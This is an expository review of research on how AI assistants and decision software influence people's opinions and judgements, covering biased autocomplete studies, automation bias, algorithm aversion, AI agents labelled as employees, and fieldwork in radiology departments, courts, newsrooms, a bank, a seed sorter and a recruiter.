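*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) covers two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some had an assistant that favoured the tests, and others read the AI's arguments as a list before they began. Dolan reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) that the assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing unaided, and had a stronger effect than the list. Since the list and the suggestions argued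 the same side, this difference suggests that the assistant had more influence because it presented its arguments while people were writing, although suggestions that adapt to a writer's text are not quite the same as a fixed list.

Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of those who used the assistant moved in the direction of its bias, while the control group's did not move. Telling people about the bias, either beforehand or afterwards, made no difference.

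Dolan writes that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions in the first experiment. Williams-Ceci says more cautiously that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could mean only that the average shifted when they were included. Several of the researchers had worked on the 2023 study, so the newer study is not an independent replication. Nobody has yet shown how long the change lasts.

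One reason warnings about an assistant's bias fail may be that people think its text expresses their own views. Two participants interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (2026), a qualitative study, read every suggestion in full for the first few sentences, then began pressing tab without reading to the end. They had agreed with the early suggestions and saw no reason to keep checking. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI version of it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases. In about half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph had.

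That preference also makes influence harder to judge. A person may not be able to tell whether an assistant has helped her find the words for her opinion or has slightly changed the opinion itself.

All these experiments used opinions on public issues, and the most striking ones used assistants that researchers had deliberately made one-sided. A caseworker writing an assessment is constrained by facts and probably has more at stake than the participants did. But Jakesch and colleagues produced their effect with only a couple of short hidden instructions, and an employer could write similar ones. A council that told its assistant to "emphasise the applicant's ability to cope" would be doing much the same thing, perhaps without thinking of it as persuasion.

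### Who judges first

One obvious remedy is to have people make up their own minds before they see the AI's output. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tried this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, which runs pet healthcare businesses. Each looked at the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave each finding a confidence score and put a red triangle beside any that scored 60% or more.

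Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the software's output, and could then revise it. Everyone had the same software and images, so any difference between the groups comes from when they saw the output or from chance differences between the radiologists.

Participants who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with 71% of its flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who judged first. With so few participants, that gap could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The effect of the red triangle is clearer. A finding that scores 61% is barely more likely to be real than one that scores 59%, but only the first gets a triangle. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that crossing this threshold raised the chance of a positive diagnosis by 24 percentage points among those who saw the output from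 the start and by 11 points among those who judged first.

Radiologists who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's output were more accurate when the AI was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. On findings where radiologists seldom disagree, they were correct 66% of the time when the AI had made a mistake, compared with 62% for those who saw the output early. When the AI was correct, they scored 94%, compared with 96%. The AI was more accurate overall than either group, so radiologists had little to gain by resisting it. Seeing the output early made almost no difference on findings that needed immediate treatment, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over those anyway.

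The radiologists who judged first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, and accepted the AI's answer in about 5% of the cases where it differed from theirs. They spent no longer on each X-ray than the other group, which should reassure employers who worry that a second step would take more time, but may also mean they barely considered the AI's answer.

People sometimes give up their first answer more easily. In a later set of experiments, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that the researchers had made biased. When the AI disagreed, participants changed their answer on about 33% of trials. They had no professional training and the faces were hard to judge, so the AI's answer may have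 seemed as good as their own. Making an independent judgement first seems to protect people who have good reason to be confident in that judgement, so it may be least effective for new staff, who need the protection most.

Judging before seeing the AI's output is also hard to apply to summaries. The radiologist can do it because an X-ray takes only a minute or two to read. A caseworker would have to read the 60 pages, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her. An office could ask caseworkers to do this for a random sample of files and compare the results, which would at least show how often its summaries leave out something decisive.

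### Sorting, searching and what never comes up

An assistant that sorts cases can keep a caseworker from looking at some of them, which a poor summary does not do. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers who study only who wins open disputes miss a second kind of power, the power to keep some matters from coming up for decision. This is one form of *agenda-setting*, or influence over which questions people consider.

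An assistant that sorts an inbox can affect who gets help in time. Say a housing office gets 100 messages a day and has time to answer 40. The assistant marks some as urgent and the rest as routine. A tenant writes that "the men are coming on Thursday", meaning bailiffs. The assistant marks her message as routine, and nobody reads it until Friday. No official refused to help her, and the assistant made no recommendation for staff to overrule, so an auditor who checked how often staff overrule it would find nothing wrong.

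Bachrach and Baratz wrote about people and groups who benefit when an issue stays off the agenda. The tenant's message can disappear without anyone benefiting or intending it, and the effect on her is the same. This is a reason to examine what the assistant sorts to the bottom as well as what staff decide about the items it sorts to the top.

Many companies now let employees put questions to an assistant that searches internal documents and writes an answer. Gausen, Mitra and Lindley (2023), in *A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access*, describe how such a system could change whose knowledge counts in an organisation. They built the framework from earlier research and two workshops with colleagues in technology, and did not test it in a workplace. The effects they describe are therefore possibilities to check, and they do not estimate how common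 these effects are.

The system can find only what someone has written down in a form it can read. If it handles reports well and diagrams badly, people who work in diagrams become less visible. It may also quote a document without showing who wrote it or that it was only a draft. An employee who would have discounted a trainee's rough notes then reads them in the same confident prose as the official policy. If the system measures expertise by how many documents someone has written on a subject, it will send questions to prolific writers, who may not know the most.

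A conventional search returns a list of documents, so the reader can see when one contradicts another. A single written answer can hide the disagreement, which is another case of uncertainty absorption, here across a whole organisation's files. Gausen and colleagues add that if the system gives everyone the same extract on a subject, that version can crowd out the others. Employees who ask different colleagues might get different answers and notice the conflict, but if they all ask the assistant, they are more likely to share the same mistake.

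Suppose a bank installed such an assistant, and its branch managers, like those Lee and colleagues interviewed, doubted the underwriting software but could seldom record their doubts. A new employee who asked the assistant how to handle an applicant bankrupted by a flood would probably get the lending rule, correctly quoted, because the managers' doubts were never in the files. If she had asked a manager, she might have heard about them. Gausen and colleagues worry that employees will stop contacting each other once the assistant becomes the "expert", and this would also make it harder for newcomers to learn whom to ask.

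## Why do people defer to a machine when they are free to disagree?

The physicians who missed serious errors in AI-drafted replies had each patient's message in front of them, and nobody had told them to accept the drafts. People often defer to a machine even when they have the evidence and would face no penalty for disagreeing. They also sometimes ignore a machine that is more accurate than they are. Psychologists have studied both habits for decades, and some of the first experiments on deference were about flying aircraft.

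### Errors of omission and commission

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to fly a simulated aircraft while monitoring a set of gauges. Some students had only the gauges, while others also had a computer that announced problems and recommended responses. The gauges were always right, but the computer sometimes made mistakes.

The computer sometimes failed to announce a problem that the gauges showed. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97% of these events, and students with it to 59%. Missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an *error of omission*. The computer also sometimes recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65% of the time. Following a wrong recommendation in this way is an *error of commission*, the other form of automation bias.

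The first pair of figures gives a rough idea of how good an aid must be before it helps. Suppose it announces a share *r* of all problems, and the person using it deals with every announcement but notices only 59% of the rest. Together they catch *r + 0.59(1 − r)*. This beats the 97% she would manage alone only if *r* is above about 0.93, so an aid that catches nine problems in ten would leave her worse off than having none. (The calculation ignores false alarms, and also whatever else she gets done while the aid keeps watch.)

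A follow-up by the same researchers, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), traced the two errors to different causes. Errors of omission came from lapses in vigilance. Errors of commission came partly from not taking other information into account and partly from believing that the computer's judgement was superior. Telling staff to stay alert may therefore do little for someone who has checked the gauges and decided she must have misread them.

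In their review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that people monitor a system poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as they normally do for a caseworker with a full inbox. *Mind in the Machine* (2018) describes earlier studies in which people conformed more when a task was hard and the other party seemed competent at it, while it mattered less whether that party was a machine.

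Experience only partly protects people from following a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

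### When people reject good advice

Other experiments seem to show the opposite tendency. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people tie their pay to either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and how they turned out were less likely to choose the model, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

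In one experiment in *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. They moved about 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Experts who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

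The two sets of findings are compatible because the participants had different information. Those in the weight experiment had not seen the algorithm fail, and they were comparing it with strangers. Those in the forecasting experiments had watched it make mistakes. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and did not think the decision had to be tailored to an individual. Otherwise, they preferred the human. On this account, a caseworker might accept a program's calculation of a benefit but resist its assessment of whether a mother is coping.

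Both tendencies can make decisions worse. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. If people knew when to defer, the combination should have done at least as well as the better of the two.

A well-known experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, found the same difficulty among highly paid professionals. The participants were 758 management consultants from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), some of whom used the model. When tasks were within its abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of them and worked 25.1% faster, according to HR Leader, a trade magazine. On one task beyond its abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. Models have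 improved greatly since, so the task GPT-4 failed is a poor guide to what a current model would fail, but users still have to recognise such tasks.

Aversion depends on people finding out that the machine was wrong, and users of chat assistants may often not find out. A forecast can be checked once the date it covers arrives, but if an assistant drafts a refusal letter and the claimant does not appeal, the caseworker may never learn that the refusal was a mistake. Staff could therefore keep deferring to an assistant that makes more errors than a forecasting model they would have abandoned. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

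### Checking the work of an "AI employee"

Some companies give an AI agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects how well managers check the agent's work. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. About 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflows.

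About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. Managers in the same field received identical documents, but the researchers told a third that they had used an AI tool to draft them, a third that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and a third that a human employee called Alex had.

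Across the whole sample, the AI employee label made no statistically significant difference to how well managers caught errors or whether they asked for a costly second review. The effects appeared among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on the chart:

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught | 37% | 30% |
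| Asked for a second review when a needless request would cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

(The right-hand column adds the estimated effect of the label to the average for the AI tool group.)

Press reports give two figures for the drop in error-catching, 16% and 18%. The 16% comes from the paper and is a fall in the F1 score, which combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of her flags that were correct. The F1 score fell by 0.069 from 0.44, and the share of errors caught fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19%. The 18% comes from *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), an article by members of the same team. It probably refers to the share of errors caught and differs from 19% because of rounding or a different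 version of the data. BCG's summary of that article applies the 18% to managers in general, but in the paper both drops apply only to the subgroup.

Wiles explains the effect in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Someone who finds a mistake in her spreadsheet thinks she made it, but if everyone called the spreadsheet Steve, she might come to think Steve had. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that one manager told the researchers his organisation had an agent called Kevin, and that when something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

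The label "employee" did not have this effect when the drafter was human. Managers in the subgroup caught no fewer errors in Alex's work than in the AI tool's. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee differently from either a tool or a colleague.

Managers who asked for a second review may have been choosing sensibly, although Kropp told Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, that they were "passing the buck". They won extra prize tickets if they asked after catching fewer than half the errors, and lost tickets if they asked after catching more. Since the average manager caught well under half, asking was usually the right choice. With the AI employee label, the subgroup checked less well but was readier to get help when it was needed. On the paper's own measure, the label made them about 17 percentage points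 more likely to choose correctly.

The subgroup results need some caution. If 23% of the 813 had AI on the chart, that is about 60 managers under each label. The researchers could not assign managers to organisations at random, although they found no similar pattern when they split the sample by company size, technology industry or daily use of AI. Besides the job title, the descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while the other descriptions said ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, which might suggest it already worked well.

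The label also mattered less than how poorly managers checked overall. Those in the subgroup missed 63% of the errors when they thought a tool had written the documents, and 70% when they thought an AI employee had. In the earlier survey, 66% of managers with AI on the chart said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of the others.

### Freelancers who did not want to be seen agreeing

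A worker may also reject advice that she thinks is right because she worries about how accepting it would look. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, for what they understood to be an ordinary job. They sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven. After each answer they saw an AI recommendation, and if it differed from their answer, they could switch to it or keep their own.

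In Almog's study, the job paid $10, and 30% of workers would get a second one at double the rate, based partly on an HR specialist's score. For one group, the specialist saw only how accurate each worker was. For another, she also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the specialist was instructed to score them on how accurate they would be in the same task with the same AI, so nobody had a stated reason to avoid it.

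Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when their switching was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy was also lower when switching was visible, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Workers whose choices were visible spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at judging when to switch.

The AI was right 85% of the time, as Almog had told the workers, so a worker who accepted every recommendation would have scored about 85%. Even in private, the average worker scored about six points below that because she stuck too often to her own answers, and she scored nearly three points lower still when she was observed.

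Almog models a worker's choice between keeping her own answer and switching to the AI's. Let *p* be her confidence in her own answer and *κ* the probability that the AI is right. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever *p* is below *κ*. If an evaluator also penalises each switch by a fraction *λ* of the penalty for a wrong answer, she should switch only when *p* is below *κ − λ*. When *p* is between those two thresholds, she keeps her own answer even though she knows the AI's is more likely to be right.

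Almog later confirmed that the penalty was real by asking some of the rehired workers to score one another, with payment that depended on how accurate their chosen partner would be. They treated three extra switches as slightly worse than one wrong answer, which makes *λ* about a third. With *κ* at 0.85, a worker who expected to be scored that way would keep any answer she was more than about 52% sure of.

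The workers seemed most worried about appearing to lack confidence in their judgement. Almog let them choose one strength to highlight in public feedback on their profiles. The share who chose confidence in their judgement more than doubled when they believed the feedback would also reveal how much they had relied on AI. Almog told a third group that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform, but this reassurance made no difference.

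Judges facing re-election, by contrast, followed an algorithm more closely. But voters rarely know how often a judge follows the software, whereas the freelancers' evaluator saw their reliance on AI. An employer who displays staff's AI use on a dashboard may therefore discourage it, while one who punishes visible mistakes may encourage staff to rely on AI so that they can blame it.

### Obeying robots and AI supervisors

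*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016) showed people deferring to a robot in a simulated fire. The robot first led each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it performed badly on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions instead of leaving the way they had come in. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the route they knew.

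This seems to conflict with algorithm aversion, since half the participants had just seen the robot make mistakes. But they had to decide quickly, in smoke, and may have assumed that a robot acting as an emergency guide had information about the building that they lacked. They may also have suspected that a university experiment would not put them in real danger. The study shows that people can follow a faulty machine under pressure, but it is weak evidence of how often they would do so in a real fire.

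People resist a machine more when they think its instruction is morally wrong. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants, who were less willing to follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The researchers attribute part of the difference to participants seeing less of a mind in the AI. An employee told to do something unethical also already has what she needs to refuse, unlike someone in a smoke-filled corridor, who needs information about exits that a machine might have.

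Putting a robot in charge is not enough to give it influence. In an experiment by Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat, participants were more willing to take advice from a robot presented as a peer than from one presented as an authority. Saunderson told Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge* that he had expected the opposite, and that authority depends on people seeing it as legitimate. In *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw on three studies and also explain compliance by whether people consider the robot's power legitimate. Their evidence comes mostly from controlled tasks in which the researchers assigned the roles, so it may not apply to workplaces where people have had time to get used to a robot or an AI manager.

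The literature review in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes other, mixed results on robot authority. In one study, people obeyed a robot security guard more often when they perceived it as more human-like, but several others found that a human-like design made no significant difference. People were less willing to accept punishment from a robot. In another experiment, each participant worked with a human and a robot, and whichever had authority influenced the participant more. This suggests that the assigned role can matter more than whether a human or a machine holds it.

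People can also comply without being convinced. *What If It Is Wrong*, by Karli, Cao and Huang, depicts a participant cooking under a supervisor robot that has made an error. The participant asks "What if it is wrong?", checks the recipe again, and puts the wrong ingredient in the pot anyway.

### What makes people check

Some remedies make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, and the designs mainly helped people who already enjoyed effortful thinking.

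Making a decision before seeing the AI's answer does not always help. Almog's freelancers all did this and still scored below the AI, and doing so made the veterinary radiologists slightly worse at accepting correct answers.

Explanations from the AI are a less reliable remedy. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. A general briefing can also fail. In the BCG experiment, consultants without AI were right 84% of the time on the task beyond GPT-4's abilities. Those who used GPT-4 were right about 70% of the time, and those who also had a short training session on using it were right about 60% of the time.

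Holding people accountable for their decisions has worked better, at least in the laboratory. In the 2000 follow-up by Skitka and colleagues, students made fewer errors of both kinds when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not have the same effect. In an earlier study by the same group, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some of the pilots also remembered seeing evidence that supported the computer's warning when there had been none, so a written justification may be sincere and still wrong.

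Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every AI agent a human owner who answers for its mistakes, and setting minimum standards for review. Their experiment tested neither measure. An owner might check more carefully, but she would need time to do so. The managers in the experiment had 20 minutes for five documents, or four minutes each, and naming an owner would not have given them more time.

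## Why does one workplace follow a system that another ignores?

Similar software can control the work in one office and sit unused in another, so its influence depends on more than the tool itself. In Lee and colleagues' interviews, the crew stopped following a restaurant-style scheduling system as soon as nobody came to check, while bank employees could not depart from their underwriting software at all. Several researchers have studied this difference by spending months in workplaces that use the same or closely related technology and recording what staff do with it.

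### Instructions built into objects

Sociologists of technology have made two claims about how far a tool determines what its users do. One is that designers build instructions into objects. They imagine a certain kind of user and design the object around what they expect that user to do. The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich called these built-in instructions a *script*. For example, the designers of a solar lighting kit she studied chose non-standard plugs to prevent tampering, which also made the kit hard to adapt.

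Bruno Latour's best-known example is an automatic door-closer. People leave doors open and a porter costs money, so the owner of a building delegates the job of shutting the door to a spring. If the spring is strong, everyone has to push hard and get through quickly, which a small child or someone carrying a heavy parcel may not manage. The spring affects what they can do even though nobody has given them an order.

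The other claim is that users and institutions change what a technology does. Wanda Orlikowski found that technical staff at a consulting firm used a document-sharing program to work together. Consultants at the same firm, who were competing with each other for promotion, made little use of it.

These claims can be reconciled because some tools depend on people's cooperation more than others. A door-closer works even if everyone ignores it, while document-sharing software does nothing until somebody uses it. The tool should therefore matter more when a system carries out its own decisions, and the setting should matter more when the system's output has no effect unless someone uses it.

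### The same scanner in two hospitals

Stephen Barley's classic 1986 study compared two Massachusetts hospitals as they began using CT scanners, which produce cross-sectional images of the body. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) describes the study in detail. Barley shadowed the radiologists, who are doctors and interpret the images, and the technologists, who operate the machines, from before the scanners arrived until nearly nine months after they came into use. He sorted the conversations between the two groups into recurring types and measured the percentage of decisions about running the scanner that the doctors made.

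The hospital he called Suburban began with one radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and two technologists who did not. The radiologist explained what he wanted and why, and gave the technologists more freedom as they proved competent. By the end of the third week they were starting to solve problems together.

In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began taking turns in the scanning area. The technologists now knew more about CT than the doctors did, and taught them while trying not to make it obvious. Some doctors asked technologists to interpret scans, which was supposed to be the doctors' job, and some blamed them for faults in the equipment. Both sides found this uncomfortable. The doctors retreated to their office, and the technologists took over the routine decisions about scanning.

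Urban started with two radiologists who knew about CT and eight technologists who had worked only with other kinds of imaging. The doctors gave orders without reasons, contradicted their own instructions and sometimes took over the controls. The technologists concluded the orders were arbitrary and kept asking what to do next, so the doctors decided the technologists weren't trying to learn. After four weeks the doctors stayed away from the scanner to encourage independence, but the technologists followed them to their office with questions and got sarcastic replies. The doctors came back to the scanner at the end of the sixth week.

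Urban later moved out the four technologists whom the doctors thought least competent and brought in radiologists new to CT, as Suburban had done. These radiologists were readier to ask the technologists for help, and the technologists began to make a noticeable share of the decisions. But the doctors stayed beside the scanner and kept more of their traditional authority throughout the 37 weeks that Barley observed.

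The scanner did not determine who would be in charge of it. But the hospitals differed from the first day in who knew how to use it, so "setting" here may mean little more than the skills of about a dozen people. In a simulation by Black and colleagues, people learn about a machine by operating it, and those who know more about it are more likely to end up operating it, so a small early advantage can grow. The benefits of the scanner arrive soonest in the simulation when doctors and technologists are similarly skilled at running it. Black and colleagues based their model on Barley's two hospitals, so its agreement with what happened there is not independent evidence.

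### Judges and journalists who looked away

A CT scanner produces images for people to interpret. Software that scores or ranks also produces an assessment, but staff have still ignored it. Angèle Christin, a communication researcher at Stanford, compared journalism and criminal justice in *Algorithms in practice* (2017). According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), she observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015, and from 2015 gathered information on three criminal courts in the United States and one in France.

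The newsrooms had programs such as Chartbeat, which shows how many people are reading each article and for how long. Editorial managers put the software on every employee's computer and encouraged writers to follow their own traffic. In some newsrooms, writers ignored it, a few of them on principle. One writer told Christin about finding the figures stressful and trying not to get wrapped up in them.

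Many of the judges and prosecutors also did not use the risk scores that their courts had adopted. Some distrusted scores from for-profit companies, and one former prosecutor preferred "to look at actual behaviors". Christin uses the term *decoupling* for this gap between an organisation's official use of a tool and what staff do with it. Staff maintained the gap by dragging their feet, gaming the system or criticising it openly.

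Later research on courts has found much the same. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignore the recommendations of a sentencing risk tool introduced in 2020. Schwarting and Ulbricht describe judges who play down a score and keep it out of their legal reasoning. They link this to the independence the legal system gives judges. But the qualitative studies reviewed in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* found that some court staff used scores more than others.

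Resistance to a system can change where judgement is exercised. Brayne and Christin compared police with legal professionals and found that both groups feared losing their skills and being watched more closely. Both groups dragged their feet and obscured the data that the systems relied on. Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive software moves discretion to less visible parts of an organisation. For example, a judge might follow a score exactly, but an official might have already determined the score by filling in the questionnaire generously.

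Software can still influence courts. Kentucky's judges changed their decisions once a law attached a recommendation to a score they already had. Interviews and observation could also miss such an effect, because a judge may believe that she ignores the score and still set bail a little higher after seeing it. Only a comparison with similar cases would reveal the difference.

### Three radiology departments

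Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, watched radiologists use AI in three departments of one large American teaching hospital. Over ten months they spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. All three departments had neural-network tools that had good published results but did not explain individual outputs. Radiologists in all three formed their own opinion before they looked at the software's.

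The radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer searched CT scans for nodules, which appear as small white circles among hundreds of similar spots of normal tissue or bone. A radiologist went through the images in slices five millimetres thick, then one millimetre thick. When she had finished, she clicked an icon and the software circled the places it had flagged, which usually differed from the ones she had found.

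She then went back to the scan, zoomed in on each circle, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. She also scrolled through the neighbouring slices to see whether the spot continued, as a blood vessel would, or stopped abruptly, as a nodule would. One doctor who faced three unexpected circles rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the software failed one afternoon, another doctor messaged a technician, telephoned when she got no reply, and worked on a different case while she waited. She wrote her report without the AI only when she learned that the service was down.

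Breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on a typical case. With one click, they could see the areas of a mammogram that their software had marked as suspicious. Again, its results usually differed from their own judgement. They looked briefly at the marked area a second time and dismissed the result. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. Over a hundred cases, one extra minute each would have added an hour and forty minutes to the day.

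The third department estimated children's bone age, which doctors use to investigate delays in growth or puberty. The software entered its estimate in the draft report before a radiologist compared an X-ray of the child's hand with standard images in a textbook. In published tests, the tool had agreed with radiologists in over 95% of cases on whether a child's bone age was normal. Its estimate of the age itself roughly matched the radiologist's in only about a third of cases, which is possible because two different ages can both fall within the normal range. Radiologists could not find out which bones the software based its estimate on.

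Only the lung radiologists regularly combined the AI's findings with their own. Radiologists in the other two departments either ignored the software or accepted its results without much reflection, according to Lebovitz and colleagues. Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's results did not always have the same effect. The lung radiologists worked in this order and routinely revised their first diagnosis, while the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment did the same and almost never revised theirs.

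One reason may be that a circle on a scan helped lung radiologists with their main worry, which was missing a nodule. They had fairly explicit criteria for deciding whether a nodule was dangerous. Breast radiologists worried more about whether an abnormality was malignant, and a mark with no reasons attached gave them little help with that. A CT scan also provides far more to examine than a single X-ray of a hand, so the lung radiologists could test the software's suggestions.

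The departments differed in their tools, images, diseases and workloads, so the study cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show which department was right, because the researchers did not have full information on what later happened to patients. The warnings that the breast radiologists ignored may have been useful or mostly false.

Their doubts do not seem to be limited to one hospital. In a Stockholm trial of about 55,000 women that compared an AI tool with human readers of mammograms, radiologists were less likely to call a woman back for further tests if only the AI had flagged her (Iversen, 2025, *Study finds radiologists less likely to recall breast cancer cases flagged only*). Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that they were up to three times more likely to trust a human's opinion than the AI's, even though the AI detected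 more cancers. Users may also have been promised too much. In a survey of 215 breast radiologists covered in AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*, 59.3% of those without AI expected it to reduce the number of women called back, but only 34.7% of those who had it reported a reduction.

### Presenting a decision that the AI has made

Unlike the radiologists, who could ignore their software, staff in the three workplaces compared in *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) could not easily overrule the AI but still had to present its decisions to other people. Each researcher had already been studying one of the workplaces, and together they had observed them for about 380 days.

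Loan consultants at a large German bank used to assess each customer themselves and could, for instance, approve a borderline loan at a higher interest rate. In 2017 management handed these decisions to an AI tool. Consultants now entered the customer's details and clicked "make a decision". If the tool refused the loan, it produced a page of reasons that often made no sense to them. One consultant had seen it refuse a customer with no debts and an above-average income because of an "unstable financial situation".

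The consultants feared that customers would see no point in visiting them, so they hid the tool by keeping the screen turned away and made up reasons, such as a new income threshold due to inflation. One remarked that the customer had no way of knowing. In a meeting that the researchers observed, a consultant insisted that a customer must have a bad entry in his credit history, though the customer could think of no debts. The loan officers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed could only apologise for refusals they did not understand. An invented reason may do more harm than such an apology, because a customer who believes it will try to fix the wrong problem.

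Bank customers seldom argued with the consultants. They visited once every few years, assumed the consultant knew best and tried another bank if they were unconvinced. The consultants got little criticism and were still hiding the tool when fieldwork ended in 2025.

Seed sorters at a biotechnology company started out in the same way, judging seeds by eye and by hand. Supply chain managers relied on their advice to decide which batch to send to which country. New machines then scanned each seed using X-rays and other imaging, classified it and sorted it immediately, so nobody had a chance to object. Of these workplaces, this one came closest to Latour's door-closer. When managers asked why a batch had done badly, sorters blamed the colour or size of the seeds, whether or not the machine had used those features to sort them.

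But the sorters dealt with the same managers repeatedly, and the managers complained that they needed more specific answers. The sorters began to study the machine's images and noticed features that might mean some seeds would come up late. They held weekly meetings with the managers, ran small projects to compare the images with results in the field, and taught managers to read the images. Although the sorters had lost the authority to sort seeds, managers now went to them with questions about the sorting and even used their explanations to reject complaints from buyers.

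Recruiters at a consumer goods firm did the opposite and drew attention to their use of AI. Senior managers had never thought much of the recruiters' judgement and often complained about the candidates they chose. From mid-2018 an AI tool selected candidates by personality traits, and recruiters no longer saw CVs. They welcomed the tool's scores because they expected managers to find them harder to dismiss. This mattered to the recruiters because their own appraisals depended on how many of their candidates passed the interview.

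Managers were impressed at first and then asked awkward questions, such as whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiters spent four months working with the developers on a new report that compared each candidate with the firm's high and low performers and suggested interview questions about weak traits. Managers began asking those questions, so the tool that had chosen whom to interview now influenced the interviews too. It also influenced hiring decisions. One manager had doubts about a candidate but argued for hiring her, partly because her AI score was the highest.

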